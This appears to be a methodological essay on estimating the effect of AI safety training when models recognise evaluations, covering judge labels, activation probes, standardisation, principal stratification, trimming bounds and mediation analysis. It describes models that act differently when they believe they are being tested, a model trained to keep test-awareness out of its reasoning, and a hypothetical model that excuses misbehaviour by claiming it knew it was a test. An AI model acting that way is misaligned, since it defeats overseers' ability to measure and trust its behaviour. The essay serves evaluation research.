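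On the Fortress prompts with the model Kimi K2.5, whether a run mentioned a test explained only 0.4% of the variation in this score, compared with 24.9% for whether its prompt produced any such mention in 100 runs. An "unaware" run was therefore about as inclined to mention a test as an "aware" run on the same prompt. In such a case, whether the filter keeps an episode depends largely on which words the model happened to sample.

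How much this matters depends on whether the model behaves differently because it recognises the test or because it writes a remark saying so. If recognition changes the behaviour, dropping the runs with a remark removes little of the influence that the laboratory wants to exclude. If writing the remark changes it, the label captures that influence. Aranguri notes the second possibility, because earlier research on Kimi K2.5 found that such remarks in its reasoning cause the model to refuse more often.

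There is evidence for both routes. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model fine-tuned to behave differently under test. When the researchers pushed its activations towards recognising a test, the test behaviour increased without a proportional increase in remarks about being tested. The remarks also reinforced the change in behaviour. The researchers found almost no verbalised awareness in most of the open-weight models they surveyed on agentic scenarios. A filter based on the text would keep nearly every episode from those models, so the result would be weak evidence of how they act when they do not suspect a test.

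### Reading awareness from activations

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes, but it measures something different from the judge. Heidari and colleagues tested probes on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random real prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the MASK prompts.

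The two measures hardly agreed about individual prompts. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it seems, because the correlation can't be high when a judge gives nearly every answer the same score. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, where 6.1% of answers scored above zero, even a probe that ranked all of those answers as the most test-like could reach only about 0.41. For the Nemotron model, where 0.17% scored above zero, the maximum is about 0.07.

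In four of the six models, the probe's best correlation with the judge was no higher than the best correlation achieved by random directions in the activations. In the other two it was only slightly higher, at 0.188 against 0.134 and 0.159 against 0.124. If the laboratory replaced the judge with a probe, it would therefore get a different set of "unaware" episodes.

Training can also change what the probe measures. Heidari and colleagues built the probe separately at each stage of OLMo 3's training and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The similarity between the base model and the later stages was 0.72 in the smaller version and 0.83 in the larger. After supervised fine-tuning, the directions barely changed, with similarities of at least 0.998. A probe built on the base model would therefore point in a somewhat different direction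 from one built on a fine-tuned model. The difference is small between later stages, but the same cut-off could still produce different errors in the two models.

These comparisons can't show which measure is right, because nobody knows in which episodes the model had recognised the test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create that ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the sign in its answers but leave both the sign and any remarks about tests out of its reasoning.

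How often the sign appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers when the model was told in the system prompt only that it belonged to this family. That rose to 94.3% when the model was also told that this was an evaluation, and fell to zero when it was told that this was not. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers without any such statement.

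Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten probes and two newer methods, the Jacobian Lens and an Activation Oracle. The Jacobian Lens translates activations into the words they make more likely. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about activations.

| Method | How often the best version ranked a marked run above an unmarked one |
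|---|---|
| Linear probes | 66.1% |
| Jacobian Lens | 71.7% |
| Activation Oracle | 63.2% |

These are medians over four sets of prompts, and on one set every method scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The figures are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best of several versions. Even a method that scored 71.7% would be a poor filter. If the scores of marked and unmarked runs followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 80% of the marked runs would also discard about half of the unmarked ones.

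The sign is an imperfect label for awareness. It was positively related to remarks that a question looked like an exam item, but weakly and negatively related to remarks about the user's intention to test the model. On two sets of agentic tasks, it appeared in only 6.3% and 0.4% of answers, even when the model had been told it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the difference between those tasks and the training prompts. A method that failed to predict the sign could therefore still detect some other kind of awareness. The results come from one model and one training recipe, but they give no reason to treat any of these methods as a reliable replacement for the judge.

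### Several kinds of awareness under one label

The label also combines kinds of suspicion that are associated with different behaviour. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports refusal rates for Qwen3-32B on 55 Fortress prompts, each run 500 times. The researchers chose these prompts because they elicited the most awareness.

| What the model's reasoning mentions | Share of runs | Refusal rate |
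|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its boundaries | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

The definition of "unaware" therefore affects the result. If the laboratory dropped only the runs that mentioned a test of boundaries, the refusal rate in the remaining runs would be 37.9% instead of 34.7%. This three-point shift is small compared with a large training effect, and it would cancel out of the comparison if it were the same in both models.

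A version of the post-treatment problem arose in the study itself. When the researchers altered Qwen's activations during its reasoning, the share of aware runs that mentioned only a test of boundaries fell from 43.9% to 19.4% in one condition. They do not conclude that the intervention changed the kind of suspicion within a run, because it also changed which runs were aware.

### A judge that reads text altered by training

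A judge can make different mistakes about two models even if neither hides anything, because training changes the text that the judge reads. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* compares a judge's labels with hand labels on 54 aware runs. The labels agreed on the kind of awareness in 91.7% of runs from the ordinary model, but in only 80.0% and 72.7% of runs from two versions with altered activations. One altered version sometimes wrote that it had to administer an evaluation, and the judge at first counted this as awareness. The percentages are rough because there were so few runs, but they show that a judge may be less accurate on one version of a model than on another.

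*Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Jerzak and Johansson, 2022) analyses a related problem in the social sciences. Researchers often use documents, such as medical records, to adjust for a cause they cannot measure directly. Treatment leakage occurs when the treatment has also affected the text, so adjusting for the text partly conditions on a post-treatment variable.

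In the simulation, the true effect of the treatment was 5. GPT-2 wrote the documents, in which some paragraphs reflected the hidden cause and others the treatment.

| What the analysis adjusted for | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| The hidden cause itself | 5.5 |
| Nothing from the documents | −2.3 |
| The full documents | −7.0 |
| The documents without the paragraphs that the treatment affected | 3.5 |
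| The documents without those paragraphs or the ones about the hidden cause | −2.9 |

Using the full documents was worse than ignoring them. The text revealed almost perfectly who had received the treatment, so there were no longer treated and untreated cases with similar documents to compare. Daoud and colleagues use the term "text distillation" for removing the affected passages. It worked well here because they had generated the documents and knew which paragraphs to remove. One simulation cannot show how large the error would be elsewhere.

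A laboratory's judge faces similar leakage if training makes the model write more briefly or cite its rules more often. The judge might mistake a remark about rules for suspicion of a test, or miss a suspicion expressed in only a few words. To check for this leakage, the laboratory could delete every remark about testing and see whether a classifier can still tell which model wrote the reasoning. If it can, the reasoning contains other traces of training that could affect the judge's labels. These may be difficult to remove because, as Daoud and colleagues point out, a treatment can affect the tone of a whole text, which leaves no separate passages to cut.

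Distillation would also help the laboratory less than it helped in the simulation, where the documents were a proxy for a cause that existed before the treatment. Training changes awareness, so even a perfect label would not remove the composition bias.

A simpler safeguard is to have people label a random sample of episodes from each model and to report the judge's errors separately for each model. This can correct for the judge's misreadings of the text, but not for awareness that the model never expressed.

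### Asking before or after the episode

The laboratory could also ask the model whether it thinks it is being tested, but asking before the task may itself create suspicion. Suppose the question lowers the untrained model's rate of misbehaviour from 40% to 38% and the trained model's from 30% to 18%, because training made it more responsive to hints of a test. Training would then appear to reduce misbehaviour by 20 percentage points, although the reduction is only 10 points when the model isn't asked.

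If the laboratory asks the model after an episode whether it thought it was being tested, the answer may depend on what the model has just done. For example, a model might take every situation as real and misbehave in 30 of 100 episodes. Training might then leave this behaviour unchanged but teach the model to excuse half of its misbehaviour by claiming it knew the situation was a test. Dropping the episodes with that claim leaves 15 cases of misbehaviour in 85 episodes, so the measured rate falls from 30% to 17.6%.

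Blackwell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a survey experiment in Kenya's Rift Valley. Participants heard a politician's campaign speech that either mentioned land disputes or did not, and then said whether they would support the candidate. The original researchers wanted to know whether the land appeal worked better on people who felt insecure about their land rights. Asking about land rights before the speech might make all participants think about the subject and hide the effect of the appeal, while asking afterwards would let the speech influence the answers.

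The original researchers therefore chose at random whether each participant answered the land question before or after the speech. Answers given before the speech accurately show how many people felt insecure, because the speech could not yet have affected them. Participants who answered afterwards show how much people support the candidate when no earlier question has influenced them. But no participant provides both measurements, so the data only place the result between a lower and an upper bound.

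The result of interest is the appeal's effect on insecure people minus its effect on secure people, which could lie anywhere from −200 to +200 percentage points. Blackwell and colleagues show that asking first does not narrow this range without further assumptions, and that asking afterwards can never narrow it further than −100 to +100. Even randomising the order does not reveal whether the difference is positive or negative.

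Narrower bounds require assumptions about how much the timing matters. One such assumption is that asking first can change support for the candidate in only one direction, and for at most a share θ of people in each group. The appeal's true effect on either group then lies within θ of the estimate, and the true difference between the two effects lies within 2θ of the estimated difference. If θ is 5% and the estimated difference is 30 points, the true difference could be from 20 to 40 points.

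For participants who answered the land question afterwards, a second limit, γ, caps the share of people whose answer depends on when they are asked or which speech they hear. In the Kenyan data, the smallest possible γ was 2%, which put the difference between 38 and 64 points. At 7%, the range reached zero. At 12%, which Blackwell and colleagues consider reasonable for this survey, it ran from −102 to +114. These ranges do not include sampling error.

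The percentages apply to one survey and one kind of comparison, but they show that altering a small share of labels can make it impossible to tell an effect's direction. On some of the tests described earlier, training changed the rate of verbalised awareness by much more than 7 points.

A laboratory could copy the randomised design by asking the question before the task in half of each model's episodes and after it in the other half. Comparing misbehaviour between the halves would show the question's average effect on each model's misbehaviour. But the design would not produce a label unaffected by training, because even a trained model's earliest answer is post-treatment. In Kenya, by contrast, an answer given before the speech could not depend on it.

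With a language model, unlike a human participant, the laboratory can pause an episode, put the question to a copy of the conversation and let the original continue without it, so the question cannot affect the behaviour that the laboratory measures. The copy may still become suspicious only because it was asked, and Donnelly and colleagues object that asking in a separate interaction does not reveal what the model recognised in the original one.

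The laboratory can record the untrained model's answers for every prompt before training begins, so training cannot change how those answers sort the prompts. The answers do not show which prompts the trained model will recognise as tests.

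## Comparing like with like: matched prompts, latent groups and bounds

A laboratory that recorded which prompt produced each run can reduce composition bias without any new runs by comparing the two models on the same mix of prompts.

### Averaging over one fixed set of prompts

Suppose half the prompts look plain and half look obviously like tests, and training changes only how often the model recognises the obvious ones as tests.

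| | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that stay unaware, plain prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Runs that stay unaware, conspicuous prompts | 60% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when unaware, plain prompts | 10% | 10% |
| Misbehaviour when unaware, conspicuous prompts | 50% | 50% |
| Misbehaviour in all unaware runs, pooled | 26% | 14% |
| Average of the two unaware rates, equal weights | 30% | 30% |

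In the pooled unaware runs, misbehaviour falls from 26% to 14%, because conspicuous prompts supply 40% of the untrained model's unaware runs and only 10% of the trained model's. To standardise, the laboratory calculates each model's unaware misbehaviour rate on each prompt and then averages these rates with the same weights for both models. With equal weights, both averages are 30%, so the comparison correctly shows no effect. In symbols:

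**Standardised comparison = Σ P(x) × { E[Y | T=1, A=0, X=x] − E[Y | T=0, A=0, X=x] }**

The sum is over all prompts, and P(x) is the weight of prompt x. *A First Course in Causal Inference* treats standardisation as one of two simple strategies for estimating effects from observational data.

The laboratory can weight the prompts to match its test or to match real use. Suppose training lowered unaware misbehaviour on conspicuous prompts from 50% to 30% and changed nothing on plain ones. Equal weights would give an improvement of 10 points, while deployment weights would give 1 point if conspicuous prompts made up only 5% of deployment.

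The standardised comparison equals the unaware controlled direct effect, averaged over the chosen prompts, if two requirements hold. Both models must have some unaware runs on every prompt, and within a prompt, nothing may influence both whether a run is unaware and whether the model would misbehave in it.

### Prompts with too few unaware runs

If the trained model recognises a prompt as a test in every run, its records contain no information about how it would behave on that prompt when unaware. Prompts on which it is rarely unaware present almost the same difficulty. If the model stays unaware in 10% of runs, ten runs have a 35% chance of including no unaware one. If it stays unaware in 2% of runs, the laboratory needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and a single unaware run gives a very poor estimate of how often a behaviour occurs.

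The laboratory could drop such prompts from both models' averages. The comparison would still be like with like, but it would exclude the prompts that the trained model most reliably recognises as tests, which may be the ones where training changed awareness most.

The laboratory could also pool similar prompts, such as all those that offer access to money, and calculate one rate for each group. Each rate would then be based on more unaware runs. But composition bias returns if the prompts within a group differ in both how tempting and how recognisable they are.

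### Causes that act within a prompt

If the other requirement fails, more runs will not help. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) show that conditioning on the observed value of an intermediate variable has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is essentially random, given the treatment and the covariates. Here the covariate is the prompt, so awareness would have to be essentially random among runs of one model on one prompt.

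It may not be a lottery, because a model's reasoning differs from run to run. Suppose that on a conspicuous prompt, half of the runs begin by drafting a cautious plan and half by drafting a bold one. Training does not change this split, or how either kind of run ends if the model stays unaware. But the trained model has learned to suspect a test when it drafts a bold plan.

| First draft | Share of runs | Misbehaviour if unaware | Untrained model stays unaware | Trained model stays unaware |
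|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 20% | 60% | 18% |
| Bold | 50% | 80% | 60% | 2% |

In 1,000 runs on this prompt, the untrained model stays unaware in 300 cautious runs and 300 bold ones. It misbehaves in 60 + 240 = 300 of those 600, or 50%. The trained model stays unaware in 90 cautious runs and 10 bold ones, and misbehaves in 18 + 8 = 26 of those 100, or 26%. Misbehaviour appears to fall from 50% to 26%, although training did not change how the model behaves when it is unaware.

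If every conspicuous prompt in the earlier example worked this way, the pooled comparison would show a false improvement of 14.4 points, and the standardised comparison would still show a false improvement of 12 points. Standardising would remove only the bias that comes from differences between prompts.

Sorting the runs by first draft as well as by prompt would remove the bias in this example. But if training also made cautious drafts more common, that change would be one of the ways training improves behaviour, and comparing only runs with similar drafts would leave it out.

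When the laboratory cannot observe the shared cause, it can calculate how strong the cause would have to be to explain the apparent effect. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues, 2014) gives a formula for an unrecorded factor that is either present or absent and changes the outcome by the same amount in both groups. The bias is the factor's effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in how common the factor is in the two groups. In the example, a bold draft raises misbehaviour by 60 points, and bold drafts make up 50% of the untrained model's unaware runs and 10% of the trained model's. The bias is therefore 60 × (−0.4) = −24 points, which accounts for the entire apparent fall from 50% to 26%.

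The laboratory can use the formula in reverse to work out how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole improvement. If the improvement is 15 points, for example, the factor might have to raise misbehaviour by 50 points and be 30 points rarer in the trained model's unaware runs. Richardson and colleagues trace this style of argument to Cornfield and others, who defended the link between smoking and lung cancer in 1959. Cornfield and others argued that smoking could be harmless only if some unmeasured factor associated with smoking was at least as strongly associated with the disease as smoking was.

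There is little evidence on how strong such factors are in language models. Aranguri's measurements on Kimi K2.5, described earlier, are mildly encouraging because they suggest that, among runs of the same prompt, whether a run mentioned a test was close to random.

### Comparing only never-aware episodes

Principal stratification avoids the problem of shared causes by comparing the models only on never-aware episodes. Frangakis and Rubin proposed it in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (2002) because the standard methods of adjusting for a post-treatment variable do not estimate causal effects.

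The difficulty is finding those episodes. If each episode involved only one model, the records would show half of what the laboratory needs. Assuming that training never removes awareness, the four groups in the records would contain these classes:

| Group in the records | Classes it contains |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, unaware | Never-aware and newly aware |
| Untrained model, aware | Always-aware |
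| Trained model, unaware | Never-aware |
| Trained model, aware | Newly aware and always-aware |

*Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* describes the same pattern for survival in a trial of telecare. If telecare never shortens anyone's life, people who survive without it would also have survived with it, and people who die despite it would also have died without it. The other two groups, people who survive with telecare and people who die without it, each mix people who would survive only with telecare and people whose survival doesn't depend on it.

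Richardson and colleagues use a study of a whooping cough vaccine in Senegal that closely resembles the laboratory's problem. The researchers followed 3,845 vaccinated and 1,020 unvaccinated children for a year. Of the 548 vaccinated children who caught the disease, 176 (32%) had severe cases, compared with 129 (63%) of the 206 unvaccinated children who caught it. The vaccine may have made infections milder. But it also prevented some infections, and the children who caught the disease despite vaccination may have had weaker immune systems. A fair comparison would include only children who would have caught the disease with or without the vaccine, and nobody can tell which of the 206 unvaccinated cases those are.

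### Running both models on the same prompt

A laboratory can run both models on the same prompt, whereas a child is either vaccinated or unvaccinated. If each model always chose the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), it would respond to a given prompt the same way every time. Running each model once on a prompt would then reveal the prompt's class, apart from errors in the awareness label. However, models in use normally choose tokens partly at random, and the most probable response may not represent the others.

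Because outputs are sampled randomly, the same prompt can fall into different classes on different runs. On a conspicuous prompt in the first example, the untrained model is unaware in 60% of runs and the trained model in 10%. These rates do not determine how many episodes are never-aware, because that depends on how the runs of one model are paired with the runs of the other.

| How the runs are paired | Never-aware | Newly aware | Always-aware | Only the untrained model aware |
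|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6% | 54% | 36% | 4% |
| With the greatest possible overlap | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| With the least possible overlap | 0% | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Coupled token generation is meant to settle the pairing by giving both models the same random numbers. A program chooses each token by drawing a random number and using it to pick from the probabilities the model has calculated. Suppose one token decides whether a model remarks on a test, and the program writes the remark whenever a number between 0 and 1 falls below the model's probability of making it. The probability is 0.4 for the untrained model and 0.9 for the trained one. If both models receive the same number, both make the remark when it is below 0.4, only the trained model does when it is between 0.4 and 0.9, and neither does when it is higher. This gives the greatest possible overlap, with 10% of episodes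 never-aware.

But a programmer could just as well have listed the tokens in the opposite order for one of the models. Each model would make the remark as often as before, yet the pairs would have the least possible overlap and no episode would be never-aware. In longer texts, once the two models have written different tokens, the shared numbers apply to different sentences, so the connection between paired runs probably weakens.

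Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, argue that principal stratification is meaningful only in rare cases with strong functional dependence, and may not be appropriate even then. Shared random numbers create such dependence, because the model, the prompt and the numbers together determine the result. But the latent groups then depend partly on how someone wrote the sampling program. Sharing random numbers is easier to defend as a way to estimate the total effect more precisely, since some of the random variation in paired runs may cancel out.

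A laboratory could instead classify whole prompts by how often each model recognises them as tests. It would then have to decide how close two rates must be to count as the same. Zorzetto, Canale and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Principal Stratification with Continuous Post-Treatment Variables*, discuss this problem for continuous variables such as pollution levels. Such variables produce infinitely many possible classes, and the chance that a unit's value is exactly the same under both treatments is zero. Researchers often split the variable at a cut-off, but the cut-off can be arbitrary and may affect the conclusion.

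Zorzetto and colleagues use a statistical model that groups units with similar expected values. Each unit has a positive probability of belonging to a class that the treatment left unchanged, and the final estimate reflects the uncertainty about each unit's class. A laboratory could apply this to awareness rates or graded judge scores, though the result would depend on the statistical model's assumptions about how awareness and misbehaviour vary with the prompts' recorded features.

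If the laboratory sorts prompts with a simple cut-off, it should use separate runs for sorting and for measuring misbehaviour. Otherwise the chance variation that put a prompt in the "unchanged" class could also affect the misbehaviour rate measured there. In the first example, keeping prompts with at least 85% unaware runs in both models would select all of the plain prompts, and the estimated effect on them would correctly be zero. Raising the threshold to 95% would exclude every prompt.

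### Whether never-aware episodes are the right group

Even if the laboratory could identify the never-aware episodes perfectly, the effect of safety training in those episodes might not answer its question. Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, accepts that the classes can be useful for deriving bounds and that some questions are about one class. But he argues that "frameworks should serve, not alter research questions", and objects when researchers estimate an effect within a class only because the method allows it.

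Pearl's main example is the direct effect. Under principal stratification, this effect is defined only for units where the treatment did not change the mediator, which leaves out every unit that the treatment affects both directly and through the mediator. He points out the odd result that the direct effect of a grandfather's income on a child's education would be defined only in families where that income had not affected the father's education.

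The laboratory would face a similar problem if the never-aware prompts were mostly bland. Suppose neither model misbehaves on them. On tempting prompts, suppose training halves how often an unaware model misbehaves but also makes the model recognise the test. The never-aware effect would be zero, because the method excludes the tempting prompts, where training reduced misbehaviour.

Donald Rubin took the opposite view. Pearl quotes him as calling direct and indirect effects "generally ill-defined and often more deceptive than helpful" in real problems. Pearl attributes the disagreement to a rule against treating a mediator as a cause unless someone can manipulate it. He considers the rule unjustified, since a causal mechanism does not depend on whether we have the technology to manipulate its parts. With language models, researchers may be able to manipulate awareness anyway, at least roughly.

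*Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl*, a reply from researchers who work on vaccine trials, argues that some of these effects are of scientific interest, including certain effects of a vaccine on what happens after infection. It also concedes part of Pearl's case, concluding that another effect of this type, used to judge whether an immune measurement can stand in for protection against disease, is not of ultimate interest.

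The defence of the vaccine effects applies only partly to the laboratory. A child who was never infected has no severity of infection to measure, so only children who would be infected under either treatment can have a severity under both. But every episode has a misbehaviour outcome, whether the model is aware or not. It also makes sense to take a prompt that the model recognises as a test only after training, and ask what the trained model would have done if it had not recognised the test. That question may matter more for real use.

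The size of the class matters too. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* notes that such an effect applies to an unknown part of the population, and that its role in decisions may be unclear if that part is small or does not exist. On tests where the trained model is aware in 80% of episodes, at most 20% can be never-aware. The paper also notes that estimating the effect requires assumptions that no real experiment could disprove, a problem that separable effects avoid.

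### Bounds from trimming

If the laboratory does want the never-aware effect, it can find the range of values that its records allow without identifying the individual episodes. In the earlier example with 500 never-aware, 300 newly aware and 200 always-aware prompts, the laboratory sees only these totals for unaware episodes:

- the untrained model misbehaves in 200 of 800 (25%);
- the trained model misbehaves in 50 of 500 (10%).

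If we again assume that training never removes awareness, all 500 of the trained model's unaware episodes are never-aware, so its rate in that class is exactly 10%. The untrained model's 800 unaware episodes include the same 500, mixed with 300 newly aware ones.

At one extreme, all 200 cases of misbehaviour are among the 500 never-aware episodes, and the untrained model misbehaves in 200/500 = 40% of them. At the other, all 200 are among the 300 newly aware episodes, and the untrained model's rate on never-aware episodes is zero. The effect of training on never-aware episodes therefore lies between 10 − 40 = −30 points and 10 − 0 = +10 points, a range that includes the example's true value of zero.

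These are called trimming bounds because the calculation removes the 300 best-behaved or the 300 worst-behaved episodes from the untrained model's group. Richardson and colleagues credit them to three papers from 2003, one of them by Zhang and Rubin, and economists often call them Lee bounds after David Lee. To write them in general form, let r0 and r1 be the untrained and trained models' misbehaviour rates in their unaware episodes. Let q be the trained model's share of unaware episodes divided by the untrained model's, here 50/80 = 0.625. The untrained model's never-aware rate then lies between these limits:

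**Lowest rate = (r0 − (1 − q)) / q, or 0 if this is negative**

**Highest rate = r0 / q, or 1 if this is greater than 1**

Subtracting each limit from r1 gives the bounds on the effect. For the whooping cough vaccine, Richardson and colleagues obtain bounds of −57 and −15 points. If we ignore sampling error and assume that the vaccine never causes an infection, it therefore reduced the risk of severe disease in children who would have been infected with or without it.

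The bounds are narrow only when training has little effect on awareness. The table below combines three changes in verbalised awareness reported earlier with invented misbehaviour rates. In every row, the misbehaviour rate in unaware episodes falls from 30% to 15%.

| Change in awareness | Bounds on the never-aware effect |
|---|---|
| 3.8% to 6.1% (OLMo 3) | −15.7 to −13.3 points |
| 2% to 20.6% (o3) | −22.0 to +1.4 points |
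| 20% to 80% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one set of staged scenarios) | −85 to +15 points |

The bounds also cannot prove an improvement when misbehaviour is too rare. If r0 is no greater than 1 − q, all of the untrained model's misbehaviour could have occurred in newly aware episodes. In the main example, r0 would have to exceed 43.75% before the bounds could rule out zero effect.

The bounds can reveal a deterioration more easily than an improvement. If the untrained model misbehaved in 1% of its unaware episodes, and q were still 0.625, its misbehavior rate on never-aware episodes could be at most 1.6%. If the trained model misbehaved in 3% of its unaware episodes, its rate on never-aware episodes would then be at least 1.4 percentage points higher than the untrained model's.

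### Narrowing or widening the range

Information about the prompts can narrow the bounds. Richardson and colleagues describe calculating bounds separately for each level of a covariate, which here would be the kind of prompt, and averaging the results. For these bounds, the averaged range is never wider than the original.

Suppose 400 of the 500 never-aware prompts are plain, and the other 100 and all 300 newly aware prompts are conspicuous. On plain prompts the two models are unaware equally often, so the effect there is known exactly, and it is zero. On conspicuous prompts the range is −90 to +10 points. Weighting the two results by the number of never-aware prompts gives −18 to +2 points, compared with −30 to +10 before.

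Dropping the assumption that training only adds awareness, by contrast, widens the range to −66.7 to +16.7 points, because anywhere from 300 to 500 of the 1,000 prompts could then be never-aware. The assumption is doubtful, since preference training lowered awareness in some OLMo models. The laboratory can partly test it by running both models many times on each prompt. A clear fall in awareness on some prompts would disprove the assumption, but even if awareness rose on every prompt, training could still have lowered it in some individual runs.

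The ends of the range represent extreme cases, so Richardson and colleagues also describe a way to explore the values between them. It compares the odds of the bad outcome (the number of cases with it divided by the number without it) in two classes. In the main example, the classes are never-aware and newly aware episodes, and the odds are those for the untrained model, which is unaware in both.

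| Odds of misbehaviour in never-aware episodes, relative to newly aware ones | Untrained model's never-aware rate | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% | 0 |
| One third | 17.1% | −7.1 points |
| Equal | 25% | −15 points |
| Three times | 31.9% | −21.9 points |

If the odds of misbehaviour are the same in newly aware episodes as in those that stay unaware, the estimate equals the unaware-only comparison. The improvement disappears only if the odds are at least nine times higher in newly aware episodes, as they are in the example. In an HIV vaccine trial, statisticians asked ten experts for a plausible range for a similar quantity. A laboratory can get better evidence than expert opinion by checking how often the untrained model, when unaware, misbehaves on prompts that the trained model usually recognises as tests.

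### A study that grouped prompts by changes in awareness

Jonnalagadda (2026) used groups much like these in *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models*, a draft report on 32,170 runs. One experiment in the report found the gap in refusals mentioned earlier, 7.5 to 13.0 points between prompts labelled as tests and prompts labelled as real use. The gap remained statistically significant in five of the six models after a correction for multiple comparisons. But the two sets contained different prompts, so differences in topic or format could explain the gap.

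Another experiment, by Jonnalagadda, did use matched prompts, running each model on the same prompts under two system prompts. One described the model only as a helpful assistant. The other stated that this was an evaluation and that safety researchers would review the response and compare it with behaviour in deployment. A judge model then checked the reasoning for remarks about testing.

Jonnalagadda tested whether these remarks explained the change in refusals by comparing prompts where a remark appeared only after the announcement with prompts where none appeared in either run. The two groups correspond roughly to newly aware and never-aware episodes. The table shows the results for Qwen3-235B on safety prompts. The changes for prompts with a new remark are derived from the other published figures.

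| | First sample | Replication on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in refusals where a remark appeared | +23.8 points (63 prompts) | +20.0 points (100 prompts) |
| Change in refusals where no remark appeared | +1.6 points (62 prompts) | +21.7 points (92 prompts) |
| Difference | +22.2 points | −1.7 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | +1.4 to +42.9 | −17.5 to +13.9 |

In the first sample, the announcement seemed to increase refusals only when the model remarked on it. Jonnalagadda committed to the analysis before running the replication, and there the difference vanished. Refusals rose by a similar amount in both samples for prompts with a remark, but in the replication they rose just as much for prompts without one. The first difference was most likely due to chance, although the replication's interval is wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction.

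The judge's errors also make the null result less informative. In a validation sample of 166 runs labelled by hand, the strict definition used for this analysis caught only 38% of the runs in which people saw a remark about testing. Some prompts in the "no remark" group may therefore belong in the "remark" group, which would tend to make the two groups look alike.

Even if the difference had replicated, it would not have shown that awareness changes behaviour. Jonnalagadda defined the groups by something that happened after the treatment, so they contain different prompts, and the announcement could affect behaviour differently on those prompts for other reasons. Jonnalagadda also points out that an early inclination to refuse could produce both the remark and the refusal, the same problem as with the cautious and bold drafts. Jonnalagadda therefore calls the estimate an association consistent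 with mediation.

The treatment was an announcement in the prompt, not safety training. The model was the same in both conditions and had been told about the evaluation in one of them, so a prompt without a remark is not one on which the model was unaware. On such prompts, the announcement lowered Claude Opus 4.7's refusals by 33.9 points but raised Qwen's by 21.7 in the replication. A laboratory could reuse the design by replacing the two system prompts with the untrained and trained models. It should then run each model many times per prompt, because a single run of each, as in this study, can put a prompt in the wrong group by chance.

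## Mediation analysis and the assumptions it needs

Mediation analysis uses every episode, including the aware ones, to estimate how much of the total effect of training passes through awareness and how much does not. The approach goes back to James Robins and Sander Greenland, who defined the pure direct effect in 1992. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it with giving up smoking, where the question is what fraction of the effect on heart attacks does not pass through high blood pressure. Pearl adopted the definition in 2001, renamed the effect the natural direct effect, and worked out when ordinary data are enough to calculate it.

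### The mediation formula

Ordinary runs never show Y(1,A(0)), the trained model's behaviour with the untrained model's awareness, but the mediation formula builds its average from them:

**E[Y(1,A(0))] = Σ over x and a of E[Y | T=1, A=a, X=x] × P(A=a | T=0, X=x) × P(x)**

For each prompt, the laboratory takes the trained model's misbehaviour rates in its aware and unaware runs. It weights them by how often the untrained model was aware and unaware on the same prompt, then averages over prompts. With the four misbehaviour rates used earlier, the formula gives 25%, so the direct effect is again −11 points and the indirect effect −10.

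When the mediator has only two values, the indirect effect on each prompt is the rise in awareness multiplied by the difference that awareness makes to the trained model's behaviour. *A First Course in Causal Inference* describes a paradox that follows from this. The indirect effect can be an increase in misbehaviour even when training raises awareness and awareness reduces misbehaviour on average across the two models. This happens if, for example, awareness lowers misbehaviour by 30 points in the untrained model but raises it by 10 points in the trained one.

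### Which assumptions hold by design

The textbook lists four assumptions that the formula needs. In the table, two quantities are "independent" if, among runs on the same prompt, knowing one does not help predict the other.

| Assumption | What it means for the laboratory | Does the design guarantee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training is independent of Y(t,a) | No difference between the two sets of prompts affects misbehaviour | Yes, both models run on every prompt |
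| Training is independent of A(t) | No difference between the two sets of prompts affects awareness | Yes, for the same reason |
| Awareness is independent of Y(t,a) within each model | Nothing else in a run affects both awareness and misbehaviour | No, the laboratory does not assign awareness |
| A(t′) is independent of Y(t,a), even across models | One model's awareness carries no information about how the other would behave | Only in part |

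Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, derive the same formula from a condition called sequential ignorability. The treatment must be as good as random given the characteristics recorded beforehand, and the mediator must be as good as random given the treatment and those characteristics. On every prompt, each model must also be aware of being tested in some runs and unaware in others, which is stricter than the requirement for standardisation.

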